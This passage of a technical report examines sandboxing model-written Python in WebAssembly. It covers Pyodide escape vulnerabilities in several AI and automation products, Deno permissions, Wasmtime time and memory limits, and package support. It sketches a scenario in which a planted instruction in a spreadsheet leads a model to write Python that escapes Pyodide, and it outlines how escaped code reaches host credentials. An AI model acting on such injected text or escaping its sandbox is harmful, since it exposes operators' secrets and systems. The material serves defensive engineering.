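| n8n, workflow automation | Node.js | Commands on the server, with the credentials of connected services | CVE-2025-68668, 9.9 | Moved Python to external runners |
| Grist, spreadsheets | Node.js | Commands on the server, with documents and credentials | CVE-2026-24002, 9.0 or 9.1 | Moved Pyodide to Deno in version 1.7.9 |
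| Cohere Terrarium, code execution | Node.js in a container | Whatever the process in the container could use | CVE-2026-61522, 9.3 | Archived without a fix |
| smolagents, AI agents | Deno | The ability to start programs | CVE-2026-10613, 8.3 | Removed the Pyodide option |
| langchain-sandbox, code execution | Deno | A function for running shell commands, with disputed effect | None | Archived |
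| stlite, data applications | Electron's browser window, or Node.js by choice | With Node.js, whatever the desktop application could use | None | No code change |
| cibuildwheel, package building | Node.js | Files and credentials on the build machine | None | No code change |

The seven products were exposed to quite different degrees, although at least four had similar scores. Grist, smolagents, stlite and cibuildwheel ran Pyodide in the vulnerable way only if someone chose an optional setting. Attacking n8n required permission to create or edit workflows. In Terrarium's tested configuration, anyone who could reach its web interface could submit code without logging in.

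Grist is a spreadsheet that uses Python for its formulas. A document can contain a hostile formula, so the victim only has to open the document. Tokarev (2026) warns at length in *Cellbreak* that an escape could compromise a hosted service with many customers, but reports near the end that Grist's own hosted service uses gVisor, which Grist has long recommended for production. People who ran Grist themselves and had selected Pyodide were at risk. Some had good reason to select it, because gVisor doesn't work everywhere.

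Tokarev gives the Grist flaw a score of 9.1, but the ratings he lists for it work out to 9.0, the score in CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-24002*. The difference has no practical importance. The two Cyera publications also give different dates for Grist's fix. The August study puts it in December, but in Tokarev's timeline he reported the flaw on 30 December 2025 and Grist released the fix on 20 January 2026. The January date is almost certainly right, since the timeline names the release.

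### When smolagents removed its Pyodide sandbox

smolagents is a library from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools, and its agents act by writing Python. When Hugging Face added the Pyodide option in version 1.20.0, one of its developers announced that isolated execution meant "no host access", in a post on Hugging Face. The announcement for the next version recommended the same option, alongside Docker and a cloud service, for untrusted code.

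Tokarev and Pearl date the removal of this option to "early 2026" in one place and to May 2026 in another. The project's releases support the later date. On 1 May, the newest release on PyPI, Python's public package index, was still version 1.24.0 from January. Version 1.25.0 followed on 14 May and still included the Pyodide sandbox (Roucher, 2026, *smolagents 1.25.0*). The option is missing from the package page for version 1.26.0 (Hugging Face, *smolagents*), and Hugging Face had dropped it from the documentation by 2 June. The removal reached users in version 1.26.0, between mid-May and early June.

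A developer who upgrades needs another sandbox. The smolagents default, which runs the model's Python inside the application with some restrictions, is a poor substitute. For version 1.25.0, Hugging Face's *Python code executors* described this local mode as suitable for untrusted code, while the package page for the same version warned that code could bypass it. The later documentation is consistent with the warning, and Hugging Face now points users to Docker or one of three cloud services.

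### What Node.js and Deno add

Once Python code can run JavaScript, the damage depends on the program that contains the JavaScript engine. Node.js was designed to run applications that their owners trust. Code in it can normally open files, read environment variables, use the network and start other programs, all with the rights of the user account that started Node.js. (Node.js has an optional permission system, but it is off by default.)

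When Pyodide runs in the same Node.js process as an application, code that escapes the sandbox can access the application's data. In n8n, which is designed to store credentials, this data included login tokens, database passwords and keys for the services that a company had connected to its workflows. Escaped code could use these credentials to reach systems well beyond the server it ran on.

Python code can still escape by running JavaScript in Deno, but Deno blocks that JavaScript from opening any file it doesn't have permission to read.

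Suppose the monthly-totals service starts Deno with permission to read Pyodide's folder and nothing else. A planted instruction in the spreadsheet leads the model to write hostile Python that escapes from Pyodide into Deno. The code can read Pyodide's files and the spreadsheet it already had, but it can't read the database password in another folder or send the spreadsheet to an outside address. The same program could do both in Node.js.

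The permissions a product grants can undo this protection. smolagents gave Deno permission to start other programs so that agents could use their tools. The documentation described the defaults as the minimum needed for execution. Deno does not confine the programs it starts, so escaped code could launch a program to read files that Deno itself was forbidden to read. With that permission, Deno offered hardly more protection than Node.js.

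Grist's fix is a large improvement, but it is incomplete. Tokarev reports that his escapes no longer reliably run commands on the host in the standard patched configuration. According to the August study, however, Grist gave Deno permission to read environment variables, where applications often keep passwords and keys. A formula could read one of these variables and return its value in a cell. The `GRIST_PYODIDE_SKIP_DENO` setting also brings back the original flaw by running Pyodide without Deno.

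### Did one path get around Deno?

langchain-sandbox was a separate project for applications built with LangChain, a popular toolkit for AI agents. It ran Pyodide in Deno and let developers choose the permissions. Tokarev and Pearl say that Python code could still call a C function for running shell commands. They add that Deno's permission for starting programs did not apply, because the call went through Emscripten's emulation of system calls rather than Deno's own interface for starting programs. If they are right, Deno's permissions are a much weaker defence than the rest of their study suggests.

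The claim is hard to reconcile with how the layers work. WebAssembly has no instruction for system calls, and Emscripten doesn't support `fork()`, the usual Unix call for creating a process, according to Python's proposal on Emscripten support. Emscripten emulates system calls in JavaScript, which Deno runs like any other JavaScript. To create a real process on the server, that code would eventually have to call Deno, which should then check the permission, whichever interface the call came through.

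The call may have reached the emulation and started nothing on the server, or the test configuration may have allowed Deno to start programs. Deno may also have missed a check, which would be a vulnerability in Deno itself and affect many other products. However, the study reports no CVE for Deno, and its account of the case does not establish that a new process appeared on the host while the permission was off.

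The claim about langchain-sandbox seems to conflict with the researchers' own conclusion that an escape in Deno "is limited by the permissions granted to that process". In January, Tokarev had demonstrated a similar call to a C function in Grist and listed it among the escapes that Deno's permissions had made mostly harmless. The claim is best treated as unproven, but it is worth testing. Running the same call with the permission switched off and checking for a new process could settle it.

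Tokarev and Pearl report that LangChain's maintainers archived the repository after the disclosure, but report no explanation from the maintainers. An archived project receives no fixes, so developers should stop using it for untrusted code, whichever side is right about Deno.

### Who was responsible for isolation?

WebAssembly worked as specified. Tokarev and Pearl say that memory isolation still protected linear memory, but that it does not limit calls the host has made available. The Python code did reach parts of the host that the products were supposed to withhold, but "WebAssembly sandbox escape" is a slightly misleading name for these flaws because a perfect WebAssembly runtime would have behaved the same way.

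Grist accepts this view of its own product. In its advisory, reproduced in NVD's *CVE-2026-24002 Detail* (2026), Grist concedes that "pyodide on node does not have a useful sandbox barrier". It describes the design as inadequate instead of blaming one faulty check.

The maintainers of stlite and cibuildwheel replied that isolation is the job of whoever deploys their software. This argument is strong for cibuildwheel, which builds Python packages for many platforms and runs each package's tests, often on a service that also holds the credentials for publishing the package. A malicious test could escape from Pyodide and steal those credentials. But a package's tests usually also run as ordinary Python on the other platforms it supports, where a malicious test could steal them without having to escape a sandbox, so Pyodide adds little to a risk that the build machine's owner already has to manage.

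Tokarev and Pearl compare this risk to the attack on xz-utils, a compression tool into which a trusted maintainer inserted a backdoor. The comparison is a fair warning about build systems but less convincing as evidence against Pyodide, because the attack they imagine would also work without Pyodide.

stlite turns data applications written with Streamlit, a Python toolkit, into web pages or desktop programs. Its users normally run an application because they trust whoever made it, much as they would with any other desktop program. By default, the desktop version runs Python in the same kind of sandboxed process that Chrome uses for web pages. A developer who wants access to the user's folders can move Pyodide into Node.js, and an escape can then use whatever the desktop program can. The developer chose that access, although the setting deserves a clear warning that it covers more than the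 selected folders.

The same defence would not work for Terrarium or the Pyodide option in smolagents, because both were meant to run unchecked code, and Hugging Face promised strong isolation. Tokarev and Pearl sensibly argue that a library may leave isolation to its users if its documentation clearly says so, but a product that advertises an isolated environment has to provide one. By that standard, the headline figure of seven failed sandboxes is a little high, because cibuildwheel and stlite's Node.js mode were not advertised as barriers against hostile code.

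The study quotes no reply from Pyodide's maintainers. The project's recent work fits Pydantic's view that Pyodide was not designed to contain untrusted code. The June 2026 announcement of Pyodide 314.0 lists experimental network sockets in Node.js and several improvements to how Pyodide exchanges objects with JavaScript, but none of the announcement's headings concerns sandboxing.

That release came after the n8n and Grist disclosures but two months before the full study, so it can't count as a response to it. Still, it gave Python in Node.js more access to the outside world. This is reasonable for a project whose users want Python and JavaScript to work together, and many of them would object if the maintainers removed the link. A product team that needs a barrier should build it outside Pyodide.

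### Running Pyodide in the user's browser

Pyodide already ran in browsers when its changelog listed Node.js support as experimental. Browsers are a much safer place to run it. If the model's Python runs in the user's browser, as NVIDIA proposes, code that escapes Pyodide reaches only the web page's JavaScript, which browsers are already designed to handle as potentially hostile.

Running the code in the user's browser keeps it off the server and stops it from reading the user's disk or turning on the camera without permission. An attacker would need a flaw in the browser to get past these limits. This also saves the application computing costs, because the code runs on each user's machine.

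The user's data in the application may remain exposed. Browsers group pages by origin, which is roughly the web address of the site they came from. JavaScript on a page can read what the browser has stored for that origin, with some exceptions, and can send requests to it as the logged-in user. If the page running the model's Python comes from the same origin as the application, hostile code can retrieve the user's other spreadsheets. It can do this through Pyodide's documented link to JavaScript, without a browser flaw or the foreign-function interface.

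A developer can prevent this by putting the code in a frame with its own origin and no access to the user's login. The frame also needs a network policy, because Python code that is allowed to read the sales figures could otherwise send them to any address that accepts them. The application sends a list of allowed addresses with the page, and the browser blocks requests to any others. For the monthly totals, the list could be limited to the address that serves Pyodide and its packages.

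The same mechanism can stop a page from running text as JavaScript, and Pyodide works under that restriction, according to its changelog. The restriction should disable Emscripten's functions for running JavaScript from text, but it does not disable Pyodide's documented link to JavaScript, so the separate origin is still necessary.

NVIDIA says malicious code will either fail because Pyodide lacks something it needs, or run while confined by the browser. Its example of the first outcome is a program that fails because it tries to import a library for controlling hacking tools that isn't available. Missing libraries aren't reliable protection, because most harmful programs need no special library and Pyodide can install many packages from PyPI while it runs.

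Hostile code also controls what the page displays. It could replace the chart with a fake login form, which a user who trusts the application might fill in. Showing the code's output in a labeled frame with a visible border helps a little. An agent that works overnight also can't run code in the browser, because no user has the page open.

### Controls that address the cause

A developer can check a server-side design by assuming that the Python code can run any JavaScript, then listing everything that JavaScript in the same process could reach. In every case Cyera found, the restrictions on Python no longer mattered once the code could run arbitrary JavaScript. If a design is still acceptable under this assumption, it doesn't depend on those restrictions.

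For the monthly totals, the application could start Deno as a separate process with permission to read Pyodide's folder but no access to the network, environment variables or other programs. The application would install the packages beforehand in another process, pass the spreadsheet in as input and read the totals from the output. It would end the Deno process after each customer's task so that a hostile program couldn't tamper with later ones. A program that escaped Pyodide would then gain little beyond the spreadsheet it already had.

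Deno should not be the only barrier, because a flaw in V8 could let code bypass its permissions. Running the process inside a container, gVisor or a microVM keeps code that exploits such a flaw from reaching the rest of the server, provided the developer also keeps secrets out of that outer sandbox. Terrarium ran in a container, so the severity of an escape depended on what Cohere's users had placed in that container and which networks it could reach.

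Product teams can also limit what Python code can use inside Pyodide. Tokarev and Pearl recommend removing the foreign-function interface where the work doesn't require it, and leaving the functions that run JavaScript or shell commands out of the compiled module. Leaving those functions out is more reliable, because a program can't call a function that isn't in the module, but it requires a custom build of Pyodide that the team has to inspect again with each new version. Pyodide's documented link to JavaScript has to be restricted separately.

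A list of permitted modules is better than a list of forbidden ones because it excludes dangerous modules that nobody thought of. But the interpreter that enforces the list also runs the hostile code. The list can catch a model accidentally trying to delete files, and it makes an attack slower to develop, but it shouldn't affect what the process is allowed to hold.

For build systems, Tokarev and Pearl suggest temporary containers with short-lived credentials and no network access. A package's maintainers can go further by running the tests in one job and publishing from another, so that the publishing credential is never on the machine that runs the tests. This separation also protects against malicious tests on the platforms that don't use Pyodide.

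An application that needs only basic Python can avoid the problem by using an interpreter built for WASI. It then has no JavaScript process to defend, and its developer has to supply every outside function deliberately. However, the application loses some of the packages that make Pyodide attractive, and a careless developer can still supply a function as broad as `run_sql`.

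## How is a program stopped when it runs too long or takes too much memory?

A Python interpreter built for WASI can keep a program away from the host's files, but the program can still run forever. Suppose the model writes a loop over the rows of the sales spreadsheet and leaves out the line that moves to the next row. Every instruction in the loop is valid and every address lies inside linear memory, so Wasmtime doesn't stop it. The loop occupies a processor core until something outside interrupts it.

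Willison worries about a loop that keeps adding text to a string, which a model can write by accident. A guest program can request more linear memory while it runs, and by default Wasmtime lets that memory grow to the maximum the module declares. For a 32-bit interpreter, that maximum can be 4 GiB, so 16 such programs could use all the memory on a 64 GiB server.

### Fuel

Wasmtime can limit a guest to a budget of operations, called fuel. When the host turns fuel on, the compiler adds code to the guest that counts operations and traps when the budget runs out. Most WebAssembly instructions use one unit of fuel, and a few, such as the marker that opens a loop, use none. A guest starts with no fuel, so it traps immediately unless the host sets a budget.

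Each pass of a small loop that counts a number down to zero uses five units, one each for reading the number, loading the constant 1, subtracting, keeping the result and jumping back. Wasmtime's *Interrupting Wasm Execution* uses a budget of 10,000 units in its example, which would allow about 2,000 passes. If a mistake makes the loop endless, it traps at the same point on every run, so a developer can reproduce the failure exactly. Failures in Python code are slightly less reproducible, because CPython uses random numbers when it starts and the unit count may vary with them.

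Fuel slows the guest down. A Wasmtime user who posts as pepyakin measured an overhead of 24% to 34% in small benchmarks. Crichton, one of Wasmtime's developers, replied that most of the overhead comes from constantly loading and storing the counter, rather than from checking it. In a later experiment, pepyakin reduced the overhead to about 5% by keeping the counter in a reserved register and leaving out the checks.

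### Choosing a budget

It is hard to choose a fuel limit for Python code because one line of Python takes many WebAssembly instructions. In Willison's 2023 test, about 169 million of the 400 million units of fuel remained after CPython started. That was too few to print "hello world" ten thousand times, so each print used more than about 17,000 units on average.

Willison's MicroPython package has a default budget of 20 million units, less than a tenth of what CPython needed to start and print one line. He finds the units "hard to reason about" and isn't confident that 20 million is the right value. His doubt is reasonable, since a budget that suits one interpreter can be useless for another.

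A developer can choose the budget by measuring past jobs. Suppose 500 jobs, run with a very large budget, used between 240 million and 900 million units each. A budget of 2 billion would let the largest job double. The developer then times an endless loop with that budget. If the loop takes four seconds to trap, each runaway program will run for roughly four seconds, and the developer can decide whether that is acceptable for the service. A new build of the interpreter may need new measurements.

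An application should also report which limit a program reached. When Willison's growing-string example runs out of fuel, his command-line tool reports only that the guest exited with code 1. That message doesn't distinguish an endless loop from a correct program processing a large spreadsheet, so a model may rewrite code that was correct.

### Epochs

Fallin proposed a method with less overhead in January 2022. The host keeps a counter, called the epoch, which a timer increments at regular intervals. The compiled guest compares the epoch with a deadline each time it enters a function or jumps back to the start of a loop. If the timer fires every 10 milliseconds, a deadline set 200 ticks ahead stops the guest after about two seconds. According to the Wasmtime project, hostile code can't skip the check.

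The guest only reads the epoch, which rarely changes, so the check is fast. Wasmtime's guide gives a slowdown of around 10%. *Add epoch-based interruption for coop* (cfallin, 2022) reports that some workloads ran about twice as fast with epochs as with fuel, especially a JavaScript interpreter compiled to WebAssembly. That result is probably a better guide for Python than the small benchmarks, because CPython is also an interpreter and branches constantly.

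| Control | What it limits | Repeatable | Measured slowdown | Growth in compiled code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel | Operations the guest executes | Yes | 24–34% in one user's benchmarks | 26% |
| Epochs | Time on the clock | No | About 10% | 15%, then about 13% after a change |

The code sizes come from Fallin's test on the JavaScript interpreter.

The drawback of epochs is that they measure elapsed time. On a busy server, a guest may spend much of its two seconds waiting for a processor, so the same job can finish on one run and fail on another. Epochs still seem the better default for monthly totals, where users care about waiting time. Fuel is better if the service charges by computation or needs repeatable tests. Neither epochs nor fuel works with the Winch compiler.

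With either control, the host can pause the guest instead of trapping it, which lets many guests take turns on one thread. The host then also needs an overall timeout, because an endless loop would otherwise resume every time its turn comes.

Neither fuel nor epochs can interrupt a guest that is waiting inside a host function. If the Python code sleeps for a day, it executes no WebAssembly instructions, so it uses no fuel and never reaches an epoch check. Wasmtime recommends asynchronous host functions, which return control to the application during the wait so that a timeout can cancel the call. *Upcoming Security Release for Wasmtime on 2026-02-24* (Crichton, 2026) lists a fix for a panic that could occur when the host cancelled an asynchronous call by dropping it.

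### Memory caps

Time limits do little to stop a program from requesting a gigabyte in one statement. To limit memory, the host can supply a function that Wasmtime calls whenever a guest requests more linear memory. Ordinary loads and stores never call this function, so it should slow the program very little.

Suppose the memory cap is 256 MiB, the default in one Erlang library that embeds Wasmtime, according to its *Features* page. When the growing string needs more, the host refuses, and the guest's request returns −1, the usual sign of failure (Wasmtime, *Trait ResourceLimiter*). CPython can turn this into a `MemoryError`, which the model can read and act on. Hostile code can catch the error and keep running, but it can't exceed the cap. Instead of returning −1, the host can trap the guest.

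The memory cap applies to each linear memory separately, according to Wasmtime's *Struct StoreLimitsBuilder*. Wasmtime allows 10,000 memories by default, so a service that accepts uploaded modules must also limit the number of memories. The same applies to function tables, which also have no default size limit. A fixed Python interpreter normally has one memory, so its maximum memory use is easier to calculate.

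Runaway recursion uses up the call stack, which is outside linear memory. Wasmtime gives guests 512 KiB of stack by default and traps a guest that exceeds it. This protects the host only if the thread has that much stack left. If a developer raises the limit to 2 MiB on a thread with 512 KiB remaining, deep recursion can abort the whole process.

### When the host does the spending

A memory cap covers what the guest allocates for itself, but not memory that the host allocates on the guest's behalf. For example, a guest can request a huge block of random bytes with a single call, and the host has to build the block in its own memory before copying it to the guest. The call uses hardly any fuel and need not increase the guest's linear memory.

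CVE-2026-27204, published in February 2026, covers a group of such flaws in Wasmtime's WASI functions. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-27204* (2026), guests could create handles without limit, choose the size of the host's buffers, and pass the host very large values to copy. This could slow the host down, exhaust its memory or crash it. The flaws affected WASI 0.1 and 0.2, as well as most functions that receive text or lists through the Component Model. GitLab rates the severity at 6.5.

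Wasmtime 42.0.0 introduced these defaults:

| What the limit covers | Default |
|---|---|
| Resources, such as open handles, that a guest can allocate | 1 million |
| Data copied from the guest to the host in one call | 128 MiB |
| Random bytes returned by one request | 64 MiB |
| Headers of one web request or response | 32 KiB |

The older releases with the fix (24.0.6, 36.0.6, 40.0.4 and 41.0.4) set the same limits so high that existing programs keep working. Crichton mentions 2 GiB when describing the fix. A host that installed one of these releases and changed nothing else therefore passes a version check but has little protection.

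The version 42 defaults are probably adequate for a few guests, but the operator of a busy service should calculate how much memory the copies could take. If 100 guests each pass 128 MiB to the host at once, the copies take 12.5 GiB. The copying limit also resets with every call. If a developer's `save_report` function keeps each report in the host's memory until the session ends, a guest can save a thousand 10 MB reports and use 10 GB without exceeding the limit. Functions like this also need a limit on the total data they keep.

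The same kind of error reappeared in the newer interfaces. RustSec's *Guest controlled-size host heap allocation through WASIp3 streams* describes one rated 6.9 and fixed in versions 46.0.3 and 47.0.4. For random numbers, WASI 0.3 now handles the problem in the interface itself by letting the host return fewer bytes than the guest requested, as alexcrichton (2026) notes in *wasip3*.

### Slowing down everyone else

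A guest can also use up the disk or the network without taking much memory. Yu, Zhan and colleagues (2025) tested this on Wasmtime and Wasmer in *Exploring and Exploiting the Resource Isolation Attack Surface of WebAssembly Containers*. They ran one hostile guest at a time on an otherwise idle machine and measured how fast other programs could still use the disk.

In Wasmtime, a guest that kept forcing data onto the disk used about 10% of processor time but cut other programs' write speed from 237.5 MB per second to 0.1 and their read speed from 456 to 28. A guest that read files in large blocks used only 0.09% of processor time and left other programs with almost no disk bandwidth. Large reads caused similar losses in Wasmer. One guest in Wasmer also cut network bandwidth from 875 megabits per second to 62 while using less than 3% of processor time.

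Such a guest would use little fuel, because the operating system does nearly all the work. An epoch deadline would end the attack at the guest's next check, but the attacker could submit another program. Linux control groups (cgroups), which limit the resources of a group of processes, help only partly. While the guest was forcing data to disk, the machine was about 25% busy, but the guest's process accounted for only 10%. Yu and colleagues conclude that other parts of the system did the rest of the work, which a limit on the guest's process may not count.

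Suggested defenses against these attacks include disk quotas, cgroup limits on disk and network traffic, and monitoring for unusually frequent system calls. For model-written Python, sharing no directory is simpler and removes the file operations the attacks depend on. A read-only directory doesn't have the same effect, since large reads alone did severe damage.

### Interrupting Pyodide

Normally, pressing Ctrl-C makes the operating system interrupt Python. Pyodide has no operating system to do this, as its developer Hood Chatham explains in *Interrupt handling for wasm32-emscripten builds without pthreads*. Pyodide's *Interrupting execution* describes a substitute in which the application runs Pyodide in a web worker, a separate JavaScript thread, and shares a small block of memory with it. To interrupt the program, the application writes the number 2 into the shared memory. The interpreter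 checks this memory from time to time and raises a `KeyboardInterrupt` when it finds the 2.

This works for a user who clicks a stop button, but it depends on how the running code handles the interrupt. Python code can replace the interrupt handler with its own function. Compiled libraries and JavaScript functions called from Python won't stop unless their code checks for an interrupt. A model can also defeat the mechanism by accident if it writes a loop that catches every exception and tries again, because the loop catches the `KeyboardInterrupt` too. erlang-python, which embeds Python in a different way, has the same problem, and its guide, *Interrupting Python Code*, tells developers to destroy the whole Python context in that case.

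In a browser, the application can end the worker and start a new one. The *Interrupting Execution* page of one browser library describes its stop function this way. On a server, the application can have the operating system kill the Deno process. Python code can't catch or delay a forced kill, and the operating system reclaims all the process's memory, whether Python, JavaScript or V8 allocated it. The operating system can also limit the process's memory, which Deno can't do well itself.

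The next program then has to wait for Pyodide to start again, unless the service keeps a spare process ready. Killing Deno also may not stop other programs it has started. If Deno is allowed to start other programs, the service should run everything in one container and stop the container instead.

Running Wasmtime in a separate process is useful too. Fuel, epochs and memory caps stop most programs that exceed their limits with little overhead, and the application can kill the process if a host function hangs or allocates too much memory.

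### A crash is not an escape

An escape lets guest code reach something on the host that it was not given, while a crash stops the host without giving the guest any access. The panic caused by the `fd_renumber` bug, for instance, cannot corrupt memory or let the guest out of the sandbox, according to Julia's advisory. Sometimes a crash even results from a protection working. In one of the Winch bugs found in April 2026, guard pages turn a possible leak of up to 16 bytes into a crash, according to GCVE's *CVE-2026-35186*.

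After a crash, the operator restarts the process and looks for the program that caused it. If a program escapes the sandbox, the operator also has to replace every password the process could reach.

Wasmtime's *What is considered a security vulnerability?* counts crashes and unstoppable loops as vulnerabilities if a running guest causes them. The policy excludes those that happen during compilation, so a service that compiles uploaded modules has to set its own limits on that step.

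The harm from a crash depends on who shares the process. In a desktop application with one user, that user loses some unsaved work. If a service runs 200 customers' interpreters in one process, a single hostile program can end all 200 jobs, some of which may be halfway through changing a database. If the process takes five seconds to restart and the attacker crashes it every 20 seconds, the service is down a quarter of the time. If each customer has a separate process, the attacker interrupts only their own work.

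## Which Python programs run in WebAssembly, and which do not?

A program that stays within its time and memory limits can still fail on its first line if it imports a package the sandbox doesn't have. Models make this mistake easily because most Python code on the internet was written for ordinary computers, where a program can import pandas or run git.

### Pure Python and compiled code

A pure Python package contains only Python code. The interpreter in the sandbox runs it the same way it runs the model's program, so the package needs no changes.

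Many popular packages also contain compiled C, C++, Fortran or Rust. pandas, the usual library for tables of data, depends on NumPy, which does its arithmetic in compiled code. Developers publish packages as ready-to-install archives called wheels, and a package with compiled code needs a separate wheel for each platform. Pydantic says that one release of pydantic-core, the Rust part of its validation library, has 119 wheels. A wheel for a Linux server contains machine code that a WebAssembly runtime can't execute, so someone has to compile the package again for WebAssembly.

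Recompiling doesn't help when a program needs something the operating system normally provides. Running `git status` from Python requires starting git as a new process, which neither Emscripten nor WASI can do. The same problem can affect pure Python code. The `requests` library, which many programs use to fetch web pages, is written in Python but fails where there are no network sockets.

### Four interpreters compared

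Pyodide and the WASI build of CPython run the full Python language. MicroPython and Monty, Pydantic's interpreter written in Rust, run only part of it. Monty normally runs as ordinary machine code, but Willison has also compiled it to WebAssembly.

| | Pyodide | CPython for WASI | MicroPython | Monty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Full Python | Full Python | Reduced Python 3 | Subset of Python 3.14 |
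| Standard library | Nearly all | Most, depending on the build | Part | About 30 modules, most incomplete |
| Compiled packages | Over 300 from Pyodide, plus wheels on PyPI | Only those built into the interpreter | Only those built into the interpreter | None |
| Threads | No | No | No | No, by design |
| Subprocesses | No | No | No | No, by design |
| Sockets | Experimental, in Node.js | No | Only through host functions | No, by design |
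| Memory ceiling | 4 GiB or less | 4 GiB or less | 4 GiB or less | Set by the application |
| GPU | No direct access | No direct access | No direct access | No direct access |

The cloud company Cloudflare runs customers' Python in Pyodide, and its *Standard Library* lists 18 missing modules, most of which deal with terminals, user accounts or graphical windows. An agent's data work rarely needs them. `threading` and `multiprocessing` cause more trouble, because a program can import them and fails only when it uses them. According to *Known Limitations* for panel-live, a tool that runs Python dashboards in the browser, starting a thread raises a `RuntimeError`, and starting a process raises an `OSError` with a message that Emscripten doesn't support processes. Asynchronous code still works, because its tasks take turns on one thread.

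panel-live also says that WebAssembly has a hard memory ceiling of 2 GB. This is wrong for WebAssembly in general, since a 32-bit linear memory can reach 4 GiB, but a particular build can declare a lower maximum. A developer should check the build in use before relying on either number.

WebAssembly has no GPU instructions, so a WebAssembly program can use a GPU only through a function the host supplies. In a browser, Python code in Pyodide can use the GPU by calling JavaScript. But machine-learning libraries normally need the GPU maker's drivers, which no sandbox in the table contains.

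MicroPython can't use CPython's compiled packages because its interpreter has a different internal design. PyScript, which runs Python in web pages, added support for ulab to its MicroPython build. ulab is a small array library that resembles part of NumPy. It may be enough to average a column, but a program written for pandas would need rewriting.

### WebAssembly wheels on PyPI

Until 2026, PyPI did not accept wheels for Pyodide. The Pyodide team compiled and hosted the packages and reviewed each new one by hand, work it described as a major bottleneck. The collection held 255 packages in spring 2025 and later grew to over 300.

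The obstacle was partly technical. *PEP 783* (Chatham, 2025), a draft Python Enhancement Proposal, explains that Emscripten promises no binary compatibility between its versions. If a package and an interpreter were built with different versions, they might use different methods of passing arguments to functions, and the program could then crash or fail to load. The proposal was to use one Emscripten version, with fixed compiler settings, for each yearly release of Python. The Python community accepted it in 2026, and the platform is now called PyEmscripten.

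An installer checks a wheel's file name to see whether the wheel is compatible. Pyodide's *Platform Tags & Compatibility* gives the example of a NumPy wheel whose name ends in `cp314-cp314-pyemscripten_2026_0_wasm32.whl`. `cp314` means CPython 3.14, and `pyemscripten_2026_0` means the 2026 platform, which uses Emscripten 5.0.3. A Python 3.13 interpreter belongs to the 2025 platform and can't use this wheel. A pure Python wheel ends in `py3-none-any` and works with every version.

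PyPI's developers added support for WebAssembly wheels on 21 April 2026. Pyodide 314.0, named after Python 3.14 and announced in June, can install these wheels from PyPI while it runs. In *Publishing WASM wheels to PyPI for use with Pyodide*, Willison (2026) tried the process with Luau, a small programming language from the games company Roblox. He had already compiled Luau for Pyodide, so he asked a coding agent to package and publish it. After some iteration, the agent produced a 276 KB wheel that anyone using Pyodide can install by name.

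Willison then searched PyPI's public data and found 28 packages with wheels for the new platform on 13 June. They included pydantic_core, the typesetting program Typst and ONNX, a format for machine-learning models. The 28 also included a dummy package for testing and a weekly build of ONNX. PyPI had accepted such wheels for less than eight weeks, so the count is a poor guide to how many maintainers will eventually publish them. NumPy and pandas were not on the list, but Pyodide users could still get both from the team's own collection.

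This change makes running untrusted code riskier, because packages can now reach Pyodide without the team's manual review. A package can read everything in the interpreter's linear memory, including the sales figures. If a service lets the model install packages by name, the model could mistakenly choose a malicious one. It is safer for the developer to choose the packages and install them in advance.

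### What a package maintainer has to do

Pydantic published a guide after making its own wheels. The build runs on an automated server:

1. A tool called pyodide-build reports the Emscripten and Rust versions that match the chosen Python version.
2. The server installs those versions and compiles the package.
3. pyodide-build creates a test environment in which Pyodide takes the place of ordinary Python.
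4. The server installs the new wheel there, along with the packages the tests need, and runs the tests.

Pydantic had some trouble with the fourth step. A few testing tools don't work in Pyodide, so the maintainers had to leave them out of the packages to install. Tests that use threads or processes also fail, but maintainers can mark them to be skipped on Emscripten. The latest version of maturin, Pydantic's build tool, also still put an old platform name on wheels for Python 3.12 and 3.13, and PyPI rejects that name.

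Pydantic calls the whole process "pretty convoluted". Part of the difficulty is that Pydantic uses Rust and chose to run maturin directly. According to Pyodide's *Changelog* (2026), pyodide-build has installed Emscripten automatically since February, so maintainers who use its standard build command have less to set up. Maintainers still have to build a new wheel for each yearly Python release, because each release has its own platform version.

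### Why WASI interpreters can't use these wheels

The new wheels contain WebAssembly, but a Python interpreter built for WASI can't load them directly in Wasmtime. Their compiled code depends on Emscripten's C library and JavaScript. A forum discussion of *PEP 783* describes Emscripten as partly an operating system. WASI has a different C library and different host functions, so a wheel made for one can't work with the other, much as a Windows program can't run directly on Linux.

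The WASI build of CPython also can't load compiled packages while it runs. In Pyodide, Emscripten's JavaScript loads a package's WebAssembly module and connects it to the interpreter's linear memory and function table. Brett Cannon, who maintains Python's WASI support, noted in April 2025 that CPython for WASI has no such dynamic linking. In *Python Enhancement Proposals (PEPs) for WASI*, Cannon (2025) thought maintainers could upload WASI wheels anyway, although pip, Python's standard installer, could not use them as they were.

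For now, a developer who needs a compiled package has to build it into the interpreter, so two products that both offer "Python on WASI" can run different programs. The VMware build that Willison used in 2023 included SQLite, which is written in C. pymode, another project that runs Python on WASI, has no `sqlite3` module because nobody has compiled one for it.

Wheels for WASI also lack a standard platform name. As of March 2026, the work still to do included a proposal for one and support for sockets, which depends on WASI 0.3 and on threads (*State of WASI support for CPython*, snarky.ca, 2026). According to *PEP 816* (Cannon, 2025), Python 3.14 targets WASI 0.1, and the developers decided to skip WASI 0.2, which introduced sockets. Threads are due in WASI 0.3.1. Python's developers will normally keep the same WASI version for the lifetime of a Python release, so an application that stays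 on Python 3.14 is unlikely to get sockets just by upgrading Wasmtime.

A developer can fill some of these gaps with host functions. For example, pymode replaces Python's `socket` module with its own version, which sends network traffic through host functions. The usual security rules for host functions then apply, including a check on each destination.

### How much Python Monty accepts

In February 2026, Monty could not run a program that defined a class. By August, it supported simple classes and 13 standard modules, according to Pydantic's *The Python Subset*. By late November, Pydantic's *Limitations* listed about 30 modules, and classes could inherit from other classes written in Python.

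Monty's growth has made the monthly-totals program easier to write. In August, Monty had no `csv` module, so the model would have had to write code to split each line of the spreadsheet. In November, the program could import `csv`, convert the dates and add up the sales in a dictionary. A file in the older Latin-1 text encoding would still fail, because Monty supports only ASCII and the main Unicode encodings.

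Monty still rejects some common Python features, including `del`, which removes a variable or an entry, and `yield`, which lets a function produce values one at a time. It has no third-party packages. Pydantic's *Standard library modules* distinguishes modules that developers have not written yet, such as `enum`, from modules excluded because they would breach the sandbox, including `socket`, `subprocess` and `threading`. Later versions are unlikely to add the excluded modules.

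In return, Monty starts quickly. Pydantic's *Monty* reports 0.8 milliseconds to start a Monty sandbox, 16 for Python in Wasmtime and 2,700 for Pyodide in Deno. The comparison favours Monty, because Pydantic took Monty's sandbox from a pool that was already running and started the others from scratch.

### Eight typical tasks

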